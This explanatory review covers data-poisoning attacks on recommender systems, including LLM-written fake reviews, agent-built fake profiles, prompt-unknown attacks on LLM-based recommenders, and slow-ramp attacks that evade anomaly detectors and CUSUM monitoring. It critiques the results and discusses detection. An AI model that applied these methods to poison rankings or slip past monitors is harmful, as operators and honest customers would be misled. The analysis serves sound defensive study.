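*Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack called RAGAN that generates ratings and reviews together. It starts from the profiles of genuine users, preferring those who have rated products similar to the target product but not the target itself. A neural network alters copies of their ratings, and the attack gives the target the top rating. A language model then writes a review for each rating. "Retrieval-augmented" means the attack first looks up genuine reviews with the same star rating for similar products and gives them to the language model as examples. The attack also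 varies the writing style so the fake reviewers don't all sound alike.

RAGAN improves its profiles using feedback from two models of its own. One is a surrogate recommender that takes reviews as input, and the other is a detector that classifies users as fake or real.

The experiments used Amazon reviews of musical instruments (1,429 users and 900 products) and car products (2,928 users and 1,835 products), and a sample from Yelp (1,599 users and 1,318 businesses). Yang and colleagues compared RAGAN with ten other attacks, including random and bandwagon profiles and the gradient attack by Li and colleagues. R-Trojan, an earlier attack by some of the same researchers, is the only one of the ten that also writes reviews. It uses GPT-2, a much weaker language model. The table shows HR@10 for the musical instruments when the fake profiles equal 3% of the users.

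| Recommender under attack | Reads reviews? | Best attack without reviews | R-Trojan | RAGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF (matrix factorisation) | No | 48% | 55% | 63% |
| NCF (neural network) | No | 27% | 34% | 42% |
| LightGCN (graph of users and items) | No | 15% | 19% | 26% |
| DeepCoNN | Yes | Not tested | 40% | 56% |
| DeepCoNN++ (RAGAN's own surrogate) | Yes | Not tested | 58% | 74% |

RAGAN also did best on the other two datasets, though on Yelp it reached only 26% against DeepCoNN and 13% against LightGCN.

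Yang and colleagues take these results as evidence that good reviews strengthen an attack. The first three recommenders don't use review text, so the reviews can only have helped indirectly, by giving the surrogate better information while the attack was choosing its ratings. RAGAN also differs from the attacks without reviews in how it picks profiles to copy. Yang and colleagues don't test RAGAN with its reviews removed, and refer to the R-Trojan paper for that comparison. These figures therefore don't show how much the reviews add to the effect of fake ratings alone.

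The results for DeepCoNN are more informative. Without an attack, the target appeared in no user's top ten. With fake profiles equal to 0.5% of users (about seven accounts), R-Trojan put it in the top ten for 12% of users and RAGAN for 33%. Some of the gap may come from the ratings, but another test suggests that the text matters too. With fake profiles equal to 3% of users, RAGAN's hit ratio fell from 56% to 41% when Yang and colleagues stopped giving the language model genuine reviews as examples. Removing the surrogate's feedback instead lowered it to 30%, so good writing seems to help less than knowing what a recommender responds to. Halving the data available to the attacker lowered the hit ratio only to 52%.

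Seven accounts is a large number relative to the average product in this dataset, which has only about 11 reviews. At 3%, the attack gives the target 43 reviews, nearly four times the average. These products are comparable to a new hotel on a booking site, not to one with thousands of genuine reviews.

### Customers with a consistent history

Even well-written reviews make a fake customer unconvincing if they contradict each other, for example if the same account praises a nightclub hotel and then complains about slight noise elsewhere. Agent4SR, an attack from 2025, uses language-model agents to generate whole fake profiles, as Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems*. Each agent is a program in which a language model chooses one action after another and keeps a memory of what it has done. An agent given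 a taste for lively places can book, rate and review hotels to match.

Consistency makes the account look more like a person. It also makes the account more useful to the attacker because, like a segment profile, the account closely matches guests with similar tastes. To build a segment profile, an attacker has to find out which hotels appeal to the same guests. A language model may already contain this kind of information about famous films or large hotels, which would explain why Agent4SR is presented as an attack for people with little knowledge of the recommender. For a small guesthouse, the agent would have little information beyond the listing.

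It's hard to say how much simulation adds to simpler methods. RAGAN gives fake customers consistent tastes with less effort by copying real users. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues included Agent4SR in their comparisons of attacks, so their results can't show whether a customer invented by an AI agent does more damage than an altered copy of a real one.

### Recommenders built on language models

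A language model can also make the recommendations. The site writes out a guest's history as text, adds a hidden instruction called the system prompt, and asks the model which hotel the guest is likely to choose next. The operator usually fine-tunes an existing model first, which means training it further on the site's past guest histories. The model uses the meaning of a hotel's title and description as well as booking patterns, so the wording can raise or lower an unpopular hotel's chance of being recommended.

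Zhao and colleagues attacked a recommender of this kind without knowing its model or its system prompt. Their attack, PUDA, uses a language model to generate possible instructions, keeps the ones that best predict users' next choices, and combines and alters them over several rounds. It then trains a small surrogate model on 20% of the real interactions and on the real recommender's responses to some altered histories. Using the surrogate, PUDA rewrites the target product's title to resemble those of products the recommender favours. It also creates plausible histories for fake users, who number 2% of the real ones. Both the new titles and the fake histories go into the training data.

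The attack targeted the five least popular items in each of three datasets. On Amazon beauty products, about 800 fake accounts raised HR@10 from 0.0105% to 0.0405%. Zhao and colleagues correctly describe this as nearly four times the exposure, but with 40,226 users it is an increase from about 4 users to about 16. Even if the figures are averages for each of the five targets, the fake accounts far outnumbered the real users reached.

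On book data from Goodreads, the targets stayed out of every user's top ten. Their HR@50 rose from zero to 0.0657%, or about 4 of 6,031 users. A much older method that only inserts stray punctuation into titles reached the same figure without any fake users. The way PUDA builds fake histories may partly explain the weak results. At each step, it adds the item that makes the history most similar to the average real one. The targets are among the candidates, but the rule, as the paper describes it, does not favor them.

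*VENOMREC* (Guan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger effect on VIP5, a recommender that reads product text and images together. False text alone may do little because the image contradicts it, so the attack changes both to agree. It finds the average representation of popular products in the target product's category, then alternately edits the target's text and image to bring its representation closer to that average. The attacker adds the edited product to the histories of users under the attacker's control, who make up 0.1% of all users, or about 39 in the clothing data.

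Before the attack, the target clothing item appeared in nobody's top 20. Afterwards it was there for 72% of users, compared with 13% under the best of the ten other attacks tested. The figures for sports products and toys were 58% and 87%. To see where the effect came from, Guan and colleagues added the parts of the attack one at a time:

| Parts of the attack | Users with the target in their top 20 | In their top 5 |
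|---|---|---|
| Histories pairing the target with popular items | 27% | 1% |
| Plus altered images | 42% | 3% |
| Plus separately altered text | 56% | 7% |
| Text and images altered together | 72% | 12% |

Coordination matters, but altering the histories without changing the product's content still produces more than a third of the top-20 effect. VENOMREC's advantage over simpler attacks also varies. Against a larger version of the recommender on the toy data, VENOMREC reached 96% in the top 20, while placing the target at random positions in users' histories reached 95%.

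The target appeared in the top ten for 0.04% of users in PUDA and 26% in VENOMREC, but these figures may not measure the same thing. When VENOMREC promoted five clothing items at once, as PUDA did, its figure fell from 26% to 1%. The evaluation may also differ. VIP5's top 20 contained the item a user chose next for 34% of users, which is suspiciously high for a catalogue of 23,033 products. It looks more like the result of ranking a short list of candidates. If so, the target would reach far fewer users in a ranking of the whole catalogue.

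VENOMREC edits the numerical features that a program extracts from an image, not the image itself. To use this method in practice, a hotel owner would still have to make a normal-looking photograph that produces those features.

### Text that changes only the ranking

If a language model reads listings when it ranks hotels, the Mill's owner can rewrite his listing to sound like those of the most popular hotels, and the Mill may rise in the ranking that afternoon without any fake accounts. This is an adversarial attack, not data poisoning. Zhao and colleagues describe a 2024 attack of this kind, in which a language model rewrites the target's description after training. Restoring the old description removes the effect.

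If the site later trains on the new listing, the change can persist after the false text is removed, because the model has already learned from it. PUDA and VENOMREC both train on altered text and measure its combined effect as training data and as input for ranking. Neither paper reports how much of that effect would remain if the operator restored the original text before ranking. An operator would need that figure to judge whether deleting a false review or listing is enough or whether the model also needs retraining.

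Rewriting a title isn't necessarily dishonest, either. PUDA's example adds "long-wearing" and a weight of 0.04 oz to the title of an eyebrow pencil. If both details are true, many sellers would call this a better title. PUDA checks that the new title stays close to the old one in wording and meaning, but this doesn't establish whether the added details are accurate.

### Are the fakes undetectable?

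Fake reviews written by a language model lack the clumsy grammar and repeated sentences that once made many fake reviews easy to spot. They may still be detectable, but the three attack papers offer much weaker evidence about detection than about the attacks' effects.

Yang and colleagues call RAGAN's profiles imperceptible. Their plots show the fake users scattered among the real ones, but the plots use representations from RAGAN's own detector, which the attack had trained its profiles to fool. RAGAN's reviews also have lower perplexity than R-Trojan's, which means that a language model can predict their wording more easily. This shows that they are more fluent than R-Trojan's reviews, which come from GPT-2, but not that they look human, since machine-written text often has unusually low perplexity. They argue that existing detectors are inadequate because these look mainly at ratings,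 but they don't run any of those detectors on RAGAN's ratings.

The printed examples suggest that operators could look for repeated phrases. Two of the five-star reviews, one of a guitar tuner and one of a guitar stand, use the word "lifesaver", call the product "a fantastic value" and "highly recommend it to anyone". Two examples are weak evidence, but if such phrases recur across hundreds of reviews, comparing the reviews with each other could reveal fakes that an operator would miss when reading them one at a time.

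Zhao and colleagues don't test PUDA against a detector. They limit how far a title may change, but those limits don't cover the fake accounts. Keeping every fake history close to the average could make the accounts stand out, because real customers' histories vary much more.

Guan and colleagues tested three defences against VENOMREC. Filtering for unusual user histories made no difference, leaving the target in the top 20 for 72% of users. Standardising the altered text, for instance by removing punctuation, reduced this to 71%, and deleting rare words reduced it to 68%. All three defences failed, but none of them examines images or checks whether the image and text belong together, even though the attack is designed to change both together.

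The paper's measurements suggest that such a check might detect altered products. On clothing, the average score comparing image and text is 0.0306 for genuine products and 0.0033 for altered ones, and the other two datasets show gaps in the same direction. The main text treats the score as a deviation, which would mean the altered pairs agree better than the genuine ones, but the appendix defines it as a similarity, which would mean they agree worse. The averages differ under either reading, but they don't show how much the two groups overlap.

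Operators can also use language models to detect poisoned text. Among the defences that Wang and colleagues review, RewriteDetection splits an item's text in two and has a language model judge whether another language model has altered part of it. P-Scanner uses a language model fine-tuned on many kinds of poisoned titles to find abnormal ones. None of the three attack papers includes a test of its fakes against either defence.

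## What changes when the model keeps retraining?

Most of the experiments described so far end after one training run. A real booking site trains its model again the next night or the next week, and by then guests have reacted to the changed rankings. Those who see the Mill near the top of the page may click on it, and the next model learns from their genuine clicks. This feedback loop strengthens the bias. But guests also keep clicking on the other hotels, so the fake clicks become an older and smaller part of the data.

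A small model shows what decides between amplification and dilution. Suppose the site ranks hotels by their share of recent clicks, and each nightly update gives the newest day a weight of $a$, as in exponential smoothing. Let $e_t$ be the Mill's false excess on day $t$, meaning how many percentage points its estimated share lies above what it would have been without the attack. Then

$$e_{t+1}=(1-a)\,e_t+a\,(g\,e_t+f),$$

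where $f$ is the excess that fake clicks add directly to each day's data. The gain $g$ is the number of percentage points of extra genuine clicks that each point of excess brings in.

Once the attacker stops, $f$ is zero and each update multiplies the excess by $1-a(1-g)$. With $a=0.3$, about 3% of the excess remains after ten days if there is no feedback, and about 20% if the gain is 0.5. With a gain of 1.2, the excess grows by 79% over the same period, although it can't grow indefinitely because a page has a limited number of places. If the attacker continues and the gain is below 1, the excess settles at $f/(1-g)$, so a gain of 0.8 makes it five times as large as the fake clicks alone would.

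The gain depends partly on what the site counts. If it counts clicks, extra views can only help the Mill. If it counts clicks per view, guests who scroll past the Mill lower its score, and the gain may be negative. Booking.com uses click-through rate and net bookings, which should make it harder to keep an unappealing hotel near the top than if it counted only clicks.

### A simulated feedback loop

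*CoSimRec* (Li, Shao and Lyu, 2026) simulates the whole cycle. In each of 30 steps, accounts the attacker controls interact with the target items, and the recommender updates its rankings. Each genuine user then receives a top-ten list and may click on, like, comment on or share the items in it, which also affects the rankings. The main experiments used 200 agents, 1,000 items (40 of them targets) and user histories from public datasets of news, films and music.

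The main measure is exposure, the share of all slots in genuine users' recommendation lists that target items fill over the run. Each attack run has a matching run with the same users, items, recommender and random seed but no attack. The lift is the exposure in the attack run minus the exposure in the matching run. Both runs include the target items, so the lift excludes any exposure they would have had without the attack.

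The table shows the average lift over ten pairs of runs for the larger of two attacks, which concentrated 1,120 interactions on shared targets within short periods.

| Ranking method | News (MIND) | Films (MovieLens) | Music (LastFM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Popularity | 0.026 | 0.141 | 0.470 |
| Popularity mixed with personal and other signals | 0.084 | 0.156 | 0.394 |

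Random ranking ignores the fake interactions, so a sound measurement should show a lift near zero for it. The 0.470 lift for music means targets took 4.7 more places in an average list of ten. With 200 agents, 30 steps and ten places per list, there were at most 60,000 places to fill, so each fake interaction gained the targets at most about 25 places.

The lift combines the effect of the feedback loop with the direct effect of the fake interactions on the rankings. Separating the two would take a run in which the attack continues but genuine users' reactions never reach the recommender. Li, Shao and Lyu report that exposure depended mainly on the ranking method and the attacker's activity, which suggests that genuine users' reactions played a smaller part. When they replaced their rules for user behaviour on the news data with a model fitted to real clicks, the lift rose only from 0.085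 to 0.102, but that model predicted unseen clicks only slightly better than chance.

All the customers in these experiments are simulated, and the same invented rules govern how they react to news, films and music. The results show that a loop like this can carry fake activity into other people's lists, but they can't show how large the effect would be on a real site. They also depend heavily on the training method. On the music data, the lift was 0.259 with ordinary matrix factorisation but only 0.015 with a version trained to rank items a user had chosen above items they hadn't. The lift on the music data also fell under both popularity-based methods when the number of users grew from 200 to 1,000 and the attacker's budget stayed the same.

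### Why a small attack may never start the loop

Li, Shao and Lyu also attacked the graph-based recommender LightGCN and retrained it inside the loop. They promoted nine films, ranging from obscure to popular, one at a time, using bandwagon profiles with 20 popular fillers each. The profiles had essentially no effect on exposure at injection ratios up to 15%. The average lift in exposure was about 0.002 or less at 20%, rose to about 0.035 at 25% for both obscure and popular films, and was slightly lower at 30%. Profiles with no fillers had almost no effect at any ratio.

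The lift of 0.035 can't be compared directly with 0.470, because here the attacker was promoting one film instead of 40. If the lists had ten places, as in the main experiments, one film could fill at most a tenth of the places, and 0.035 would mean that it appeared in about a third of all lists.

A smaller test without the loop helps explain the jump. With fake profiles equal to 5% of users, one obscure film rose by more than 1,250 places on average but entered nobody's top 20. At 10% it reached the top 20 for about 5% of users, and at 20% it did so for 97%. Until a film enters a list, genuine users can't see the promotion or click because of it, so newer data can dilute the attack with no extra clicks to offset the loss. The 25% figure isn't a general threshold, since it comes from five random seeds, one way of choosing fillers and one retraining schedule.

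### A feed that follows its user's likes

Some recommenders react to a single user's latest actions without any retraining, and the loop can then be much tighter. Xing, He and Li (2026), in *The Like Trap*, studied a simulated social network that gives post $p$ the following score for user $u$:

$$s(u,p)=\text{sim}(u,p)\,\Bigl(1+\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{q\in L}\text{sim}(p,q)\Bigr).$$

Here $\text{sim}(u,p)$ measures how well the post matches the user's profile, and $L$ contains the user's five latest likes. The user sees ten posts drawn at random from a pool of the 100 highest-scoring posts.

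The attacker plants posts in five stages. Posts in the first stage match the user's profile closely, and each later stage matches it a little less but resembles the stage before. If the last ordinary post to make the pool matches the profile at 0.8, a planted post at 0.7 would normally miss the pool. But if the user has just liked five planted posts that match the profile at 0.75 and resemble the new one at 0.95, the new post scores 0.7 × 1.95 = 1.37. Under the paper's assumptions, the ordinary post resembles those five at only 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, so it scores 0.8 × 1.6 = 1.28 and loses its place. If the last ordinary post still matches the profile at 0.8, a planted post that matches it at less than about 0.59 can't stay in the pool, even if the user has just liked near-copies of it.

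In the experiments, language models played 50 users, who each browsed for 400 rounds. On average, posts from the last stage first filled half the feed between rounds 179 and 247, depending on the model. Of the 200 planted posts per user, 48 to 68 entered the pool even though their match with the profile was too low to get them in on its own, and the users liked 32 to 57 of these.

Only five likes enter the score, so a few signals have a large effect. But the attacker has to write 200 posts for one person, to compete with 2,000 ordinary ones. The set-up may also exaggerate the effect, because it removes posts from the pool once the user has liked them, so the best matches run out and weaker ones are recommended anyway. Still, the likes seem to matter, since later-stage posts took over sooner when the score used one or five recent likes than when it used none.

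The attack is data poisoning only if the operator later trains on the likes. A booking site that recommends hotels like the last five a guest viewed would have a similar weakness. But an attacker would need a chain of plausible hotel listings, which are harder to create than posts, and real guests may not click the way AI agents do.

### An attacker who adjusts as the model learns

Retraining also lets an attacker watch the result and change his plan. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, treat this as a control problem, like steering a boat in unpredictable currents. The state at time $t$ consists of the model's current parameters $\theta_t$ and the next genuine record $z_t$. The attacker's action is to replace that record with an altered one, $a_t$, from which the model learns. His running cost is

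$$c(\theta_t,z_t,a_t)=\lambda\,c_{\text{goal}}(\theta_t)+c_{\text{change}}(z_t,a_t).$$

The goal term is large when the model is far from what the attacker wants, the change term is large when he alters the record a lot, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. He tries to minimise the expected total of the weighted sum of the two terms over time, with later values counting slightly less.

The attacker knows how the model updates and sees its parameters and the data so far. He doesn't know the future records or the distribution that produces them, so he can't work out the best sequence of actions in advance. Instead, he uses a method called model predictive control. He simulates the next stretch of data from past records and plans his alterations for all of it. He makes only the first alteration, sees what data arrives next, and plans again.

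An attacker benefits from planning ahead because false data keeps affecting the model after the next update. Suppose each update moves the Mill's score a tenth of the way towards the latest data. One point of false data raises the score by 0.1 after the next update, by 0.09 after the following one, and so on, and these effects add up to 1 over time. An attacker who looks only one step ahead counts a tenth of the total benefit and so spends too little on false data.

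Zhang and colleagues compared such attackers over 500 updates of a clustering model. The total cost, which the attacker tries to minimise, was 3,643 with no attack, 3,372 for an attacker who considered only the current step, and 1,265 for one who planned 100 steps ahead. An idealised attacker who knew all the future data reached 1,256, so knowing the future would have helped the planner very little. But unlike hotel demand, which has seasons and sudden shocks, the genuine data came from a distribution that never changed, so the past was an unusually good guide to the future.

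The planner altered the data heavily at first and then made small changes to hold the model in place. This is the best strategy when the attacker's objective leaves out the risk of detection. An attacker who fears detection may prefer a slow-ramp attack, which the next section examines. A hotel owner is also much weaker than this attacker, because he can add interactions but can't alter those of genuine guests, and he sees rankings instead of parameters. Zhang and colleagues tested their attack only on simple classification and clustering models, not on a recommender.

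### Attack strength and dilution

*Attacks on Online Learners* (Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti, 2023) found that an attacker who looks only one step ahead can do almost as well as one who knows the future, which seems to contradict the results above. The results probably differ because the paper's short-sighted attacker multiplies the benefit at the next step by a factor tuned to how slowly the model changes. The factor is 50 for the settings used in the paper's theoretical analysis. In the Mill example, multiplying the immediate benefit of 0.1 by ten gives the full benefit of 1, so the attacker spends the right amount without planning further ahead.

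Their analysis uses a teacher-student set-up. A "teacher" supplies correct labels, a "student" model learns from them in batches, and the attacker shifts the labels towards the ones he wants. For a linear model and very large batches, the student settles at a relative distance from the teacher of

$$d=\frac{1}{1+C},$$

where $C$ is the attacker's cost of altering labels and $1/C$ is the attack strength. At $d=0$ the student agrees with the teacher, and at $d=1$ it agrees with the attacker.

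This distance grows smoothly with attack strength, but accuracy drops suddenly. If the attacker wants the opposite of every correct label, a student at $d=0.48$ still classifies everything correctly, while one at $d=0.52$ gets everything wrong. The drop comes at an attack strength of 1. Margiotta and colleagues saw similar drops in image classifiers. A small change in score can also move an item on or off a top-ten list, which may be why the LightGCN results jumped, but the theory doesn't cover rankings.

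Larger batches also weaken the attack when the attacker has to apply the same shift to every label in a batch. With $C=1$, their short-sighted attacker moves the student to 0.75 on average when it learns from one example at a time, but only to about 0.55 with batches of ten. This advantage of large batches disappears if the attacker can fit the shift to each example.

Their formula for mixed data is the closest this work comes to calculating dilution. If the attacker reaches only a fraction $\rho$ of each large batch and doesn't adjust for the rest, then $d=1/(1+C/\rho)$. With $C=1$, reducing the attacker's share from all the labels to a tenth lowers $d$ from 0.5 to 0.09. The teacher's labels stay correct whatever the student learns, but on a booking site the rankings influence what honest guests click on. Honest data can therefore carry some of the bias, and the formula probably overstates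 how well that data dilutes an attack.

### Preparing the model for a later batch

An attacker can also use early data to make the model fragile without making it visibly worse. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, call this the accumulative phase. When a model takes one training step on a batch $S$, its loss on separate test data changes by approximately

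$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{test}}\approx-\beta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{test}}^{\top}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{S},$$

where $\beta$ is the size of the step. Usually the two gradients point in similar directions, so their product is positive and the loss falls. During the accumulative phase, the attacker alters each batch to serve two aims. The alterations keep accuracy near its normal level, and they push the model towards parameters at which the product for one chosen later batch, the trigger, is strongly negative. Learning from the trigger then does great damage.

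The experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. An ordinary attack with one poisoned batch reduced accuracy from 83% to 72%. In the other attack, accuracy was still 82% after 1,000 updates on altered images, and then a single update on a batch of unaltered images reduced it to 28%. Inspecting that batch would have revealed nothing wrong, and an operator who watched only accuracy would have had no warning before the drop.

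It's a striking result, but it would be hard to reproduce by posing as a hotel guest. The attacker calculated every alteration from the model's current parameters, knew the trigger batch in advance, and altered every image during the accumulative phase. He also wanted to ruin the model, whereas a hotel owner wants it to work normally except for one hotel. Nobody should assume from this experiment that an outsider could do the same to a recommender. (*Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (2023) deals with detecting such attacks, and a later section covers defences for models that learn continuously.)

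Later data can also make a model forget. In *PACOL*, Liu and Ditzler (2023) attacked image classifiers that learn a series of tasks. They describe how malicious examples can damage what the model learned from an earlier task, even when they make up as little as 1% of a later task's data. Common protections against forgetting penalise changes to parameters that mattered for earlier data, so they would presumably also preserve the effect of earlier fake data.

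### Measuring the balance on a live site

None of these experiments measures the gain on a real platform. An operator could estimate it without fake accounts by moving a few randomly chosen hotels up the page for a week and leaving similar hotels alone. Any advantage the boosted hotels kept after the site had retrained several more times would show whether the extra clicks sustained the promotion or later customer data erased it. The operator would need to record views, clicks, bookings and cancellations for both groups, and how long each interaction stays in the training data. The operator should boost only a few hotels, because each one that moves up pushes another down, which distorts the comparison.

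The experiment would need more than one boost size, because a small boost may leave a hotel where guests don't see it and the gain is zero, while a hotel already at the top can't rise further. New hotels would also need a separate estimate, since they have little genuine data to offset the change. Even then, randomly chosen hotels may be more attractive than those whose owners buy fake clicks, so the experiment could overstate how much guests would reinforce a real attack.

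After detecting an attack, the operator can also estimate the gain by deleting the known fake interactions, retraining on the rest, and measuring what share of the target's excess remains. In the simple model at the start of this section, that share equals the gain after a long and steady attack. With a gain of 0.5, deleting every fake click removes only half the bias, because the other half comes from genuine guests who clicked on what the site showed them. Measuring the excess requires knowing how the hotel would have ranked without the attack. A simulation can rerun the same month without it, but a live site would need a group of visitors whose rankings came from a model trained without the affected data.

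## Why is a slow attack hard to notice?

Operators usually look for poisoned data by checking for anything, such as a day, an account or a hotel, that differs sharply from the model's predictions. But a model that keeps retraining bases its predictions on recent data, and an attacker may have supplied some of it. In a slow-ramp attack, the fake data starts small and grows in small steps, so that after each retraining the next step is close to what the model predicts.

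### A baseline that moves with the attack

The following example is invented, and its figures are calculated from the smoothing formula. Demand at a large hotel averages 100 rooms a night, with a standard deviation of 5. The site uses exponential smoothing with $a = 0.1$, so each day it moves the forecast a tenth of the way towards the latest demand. An alarm sounds when demand exceeds the forecast by 15 rooms or more. Without an attack, this happens about once every 580 days.

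Suppose an attacker adds fake bookings that grow by 0.3 rooms a day. The forecast rises too, but lags behind. Each day it moves by a tenth of the residual, so once the average residual reaches 0.3 / 0.1 = 3 rooms, the forecast also rises by 0.3 rooms a day and the gap stops widening. After 100 days, the attacker is booking 30 rooms a day and the forecast is about 27 rooms too high, but the average residual is still 3 rooms, which is less than the ordinary day-to-day variation. If the attacker had added 27 rooms on the first day, the alarm would have sounded with a probability of about 99%.

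Even this simple alarm is some use against the slow attack. With an average residual of 3, less noise is enough to set it off, so it sounds about once in 100 days instead of once in 580, and the chance of at least one alarm during the ramp is a little over half. But a single alarm on a busy day looks like chance, especially if the next day is normal.

A slow attack is harder to notice when the model adapts faster to real changes in demand. If the site had left the forecast at 100, the average residual would have equalled the fake demand and reached 15 rooms on day 50. With $a = 0.3$, the average residual would have settled at only 1 room.

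### Adding up the small residuals

A residual of 3 means little on one day, but residuals that average 3 for weeks are suspicious. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total:

$$S(t)=\max\bigl(0,\;S(t-1)+r(t)-k\bigr).$$

Here $r(t)$ is the day's residual and $k$ is an allowance that the test subtracts every day so that harmless noise doesn't build up. The total can't fall below zero, and an alarm sounds when it passes a threshold.

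With an allowance of 1.5 rooms and a threshold of 40, the test is more likely than not to catch the attack by day 43, when the forecast is about 10 rooms too high instead of 27. If demand is steady apart from random noise, the test raises a false alarm on fewer than one day in 5,000. Real hotel demand is rarely that steady, so false alarms would be more frequent.

An attacker who knows about the test can slow down. If the fake demand grows by 0.15 rooms a day, the average residual is 1.5, which the allowance cancels. Noise may still set off the alarm, but the attack no longer pushes the total steadily upwards. At this slower pace he needs 189 days to make the forecast 27 rooms too high, but the test doesn't limit how far he can eventually move it.

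Monitoring can also start too late to detect the attack. Suppose the attacker stops increasing the fake demand after day 100 and keeps it at 30 rooms a day. Three weeks later, the forecast is almost 130, and the average residual is about 0.3. A CUSUM started at that point detects nothing, because the model has been fitted to demand that includes the fake bookings. It now predicts the total accurately, although about 30 of the 130 bookings are fake.

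The operator then needs a measure that the attacker hasn't influenced, such as the number of guests who check in. If 130 bookings a night keep producing 100 arrivals, something is wrong with the bookings. A forecast saved before the attack would also show the rise of 30 rooms, but not whether the rise was genuine.

CUSUM does worse on a forecast that includes a trend, which hotels have good reasons to use. Holt's method learns the fake demand's growth of 0.3 rooms a day and adds it to its next forecast. With both of its smoothing constants at 0.1, the average residual peaks at about 1.7 rooms on day 12 and returns to zero within about five weeks, although the fake demand is still growing. The CUSUM above would accumulate less than one room from the attack.

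### The boiling-frog experiments

The best-known experiments on slow attacks come from network security and are more than fifteen years old. In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) attacked a detector that monitors a large computer network for floods of traffic meant to knock a victim offline. The detector uses principal component analysis to find a few patterns that account for most of the variation in normal traffic. It raises an alarm when the remainder, called the residual, is large.

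The detector retrains every week on the previous week's traffic, after removing everything it flagged as anomalous. Before launching a flood, the attacker sends extra junk traffic along the same route. This makes large swings on that route part of the normal pattern, so the later flood leaves a smaller residual. In the slow version, which Rubinstein and colleagues named "Boiling Frog" after the folktale, the attacker increases the junk traffic each week.

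The tested attacks increased average traffic on the attacked links by 1%, 2%, 5% or 15% a week. Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of floods. After three weeks of poisoning, it missed about 50% at 5% weekly growth and more than 70% at 15%.

The filtering before each retraining did little to stop this. At the three slower rates, the detector rejected only about 5% of the junk traffic each week. At 15% growth it rejected much more at first, but after about a month the rejection rate fell to the same level. By then the detector had learned from enough junk traffic to accept most of the rest.

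The slow attack is harder to notice than an attack within a single week, but it doesn't seem to need less junk traffic in total. The single-week attack had to raise average traffic by about 18% to make the detector miss half the floods. Rubinstein and colleagues say the slow attack needs far less, which is true of each weekly step. But if its 5% weekly growth compounds, as their description implies, traffic in the third week is about 16% above its starting level, and the attacker has added about 31% of a normal week's traffic over the three weeks.

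*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), an earlier extended abstract by the same group, reported that giving the detector more patterns to describe normal traffic didn't protect it.

The multi-week results come from simulated traffic that didn't drift. Rubinstein and colleagues had six months of real traffic, but it changed so much that the detector didn't work consistently from week to week, even without an attack. They argue that steady traffic should be the easy case for the detector, so a failure there is strong evidence of a weakness. But the experiments don't show how well a slow attack would work on real traffic that drifts.

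The attacker also had a different aim from a hotel owner who inflates a demand forecast. The attacker wanted to keep the detector from catching a later attack, whereas the hotel owner wants the inflated forecast itself. In both cases, though, retraining uses previously accepted data to define what counts as normal.

### How far can an attacker push the baseline?

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out limits for a simpler detector that averages all its training points to find a centre and flags any new point more than a distance $r$ away. If an attacker wants the detector to accept a point that is now outside this radius, his best strategy is to place every fake point just inside the boundary, in the direction he wants the centre to move. Each accepted point moves the centre and the boundary a little, so he can place the next point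 slightly further out.

How many points he needs depends on what the detector remembers. Let $D$ be the distance the centre has moved, measured in radii, $i$ the number of fake points, and $n$ the number of points the detector started with. If it keeps all its data, new points count for less and less, and

$$D\le\ln\Bigl(1+\frac{i}{n}\Bigr),\qquad\text{so}\qquad i\ge n\,(e^{D}-1).$$

If old points drop out so that the total stays at $n$, the attacker can reach $D=i/n$. The table applies both formulas to 1,000 points.

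| Distance to move the centre | Fake points needed if the detector keeps everything | Fake points needed with a fixed window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | at least 1,700 | 1,000 |
| 3 radii | at least 19,000 | 3,000 |
| 5 radii | at least 147,000 | 5,000 |

Keeping all past data is much safer, but Kloft and Laskov point out that it also stops the detector from adjusting to genuine change. They suggest keeping a large window of recent data as a compromise.

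One of the fixed-window rules they analyse moves the centre by $1/n$ of its distance to each new point. This is exponential smoothing with $a=1/n$, so the result carries over to the hotel forecast. If demand had no noise, an attacker who kept every residual just under 15 could raise the forecast by almost 1.5 rooms a day indefinitely.

These figures assume that all the new data comes from the attacker. When he controls only a share $\nu$ of it, genuine points keep pulling the centre back, and the pull gets stronger as the centre moves away. The two forces balance when $\nu=(1-\nu)D$, which gives a limit that no amount of patience can overcome:

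$$D\le\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}.$$

An attacker who supplies 5% of the data can move the centre by only about 0.05 radii on average, and one who supplies 20% can move it by 0.25.

This limit assumes that the detector keeps accepting genuine points. If the centre moves far enough, some genuine points fall outside the boundary, and the detector rejects them as anomalies. These rejected points no longer pull the centre back, so the attack speeds up. Kloft and Laskov therefore recommend monitoring the false-alarm rate and switching off learning when it passes a set level. With that rule, the limit rises only slightly. If the attacker controls 5% of the data and the maximum false-alarm rate is 0.5%, the limit rises from 0.053 to 0.058 radii.

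They tested the theory on 2,950 genuine web requests and 20 kinds of attack on web servers. They calculated that an attacker would need to send between 5.5% and 15% of the traffic, depending on the kind of attack. For one kind, the formula gave 15.2%, and in a simulation the attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%. The formula therefore seems fairly accurate, at least under their assumptions.

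Two of those assumptions are doubtful for a booking site. One is that genuine data arrives as separate records, each of which pulls the centre back. This is roughly true of clicks in a ranking model, but the forecast in the hotel example trains on one total per day, and every total includes the fake bookings. With no separate genuine records to pull the forecast back, the limit doesn't apply.

The limit also holds only if the average of the genuine data stays the same throughout the attack, but the feedback loop shifts that average. If genuine behaviour moves half as far as the centre each time the centre shifts, the limit doubles, so an attacker with 5% of the data could move the centre by about 0.11 radii instead of 0.05.

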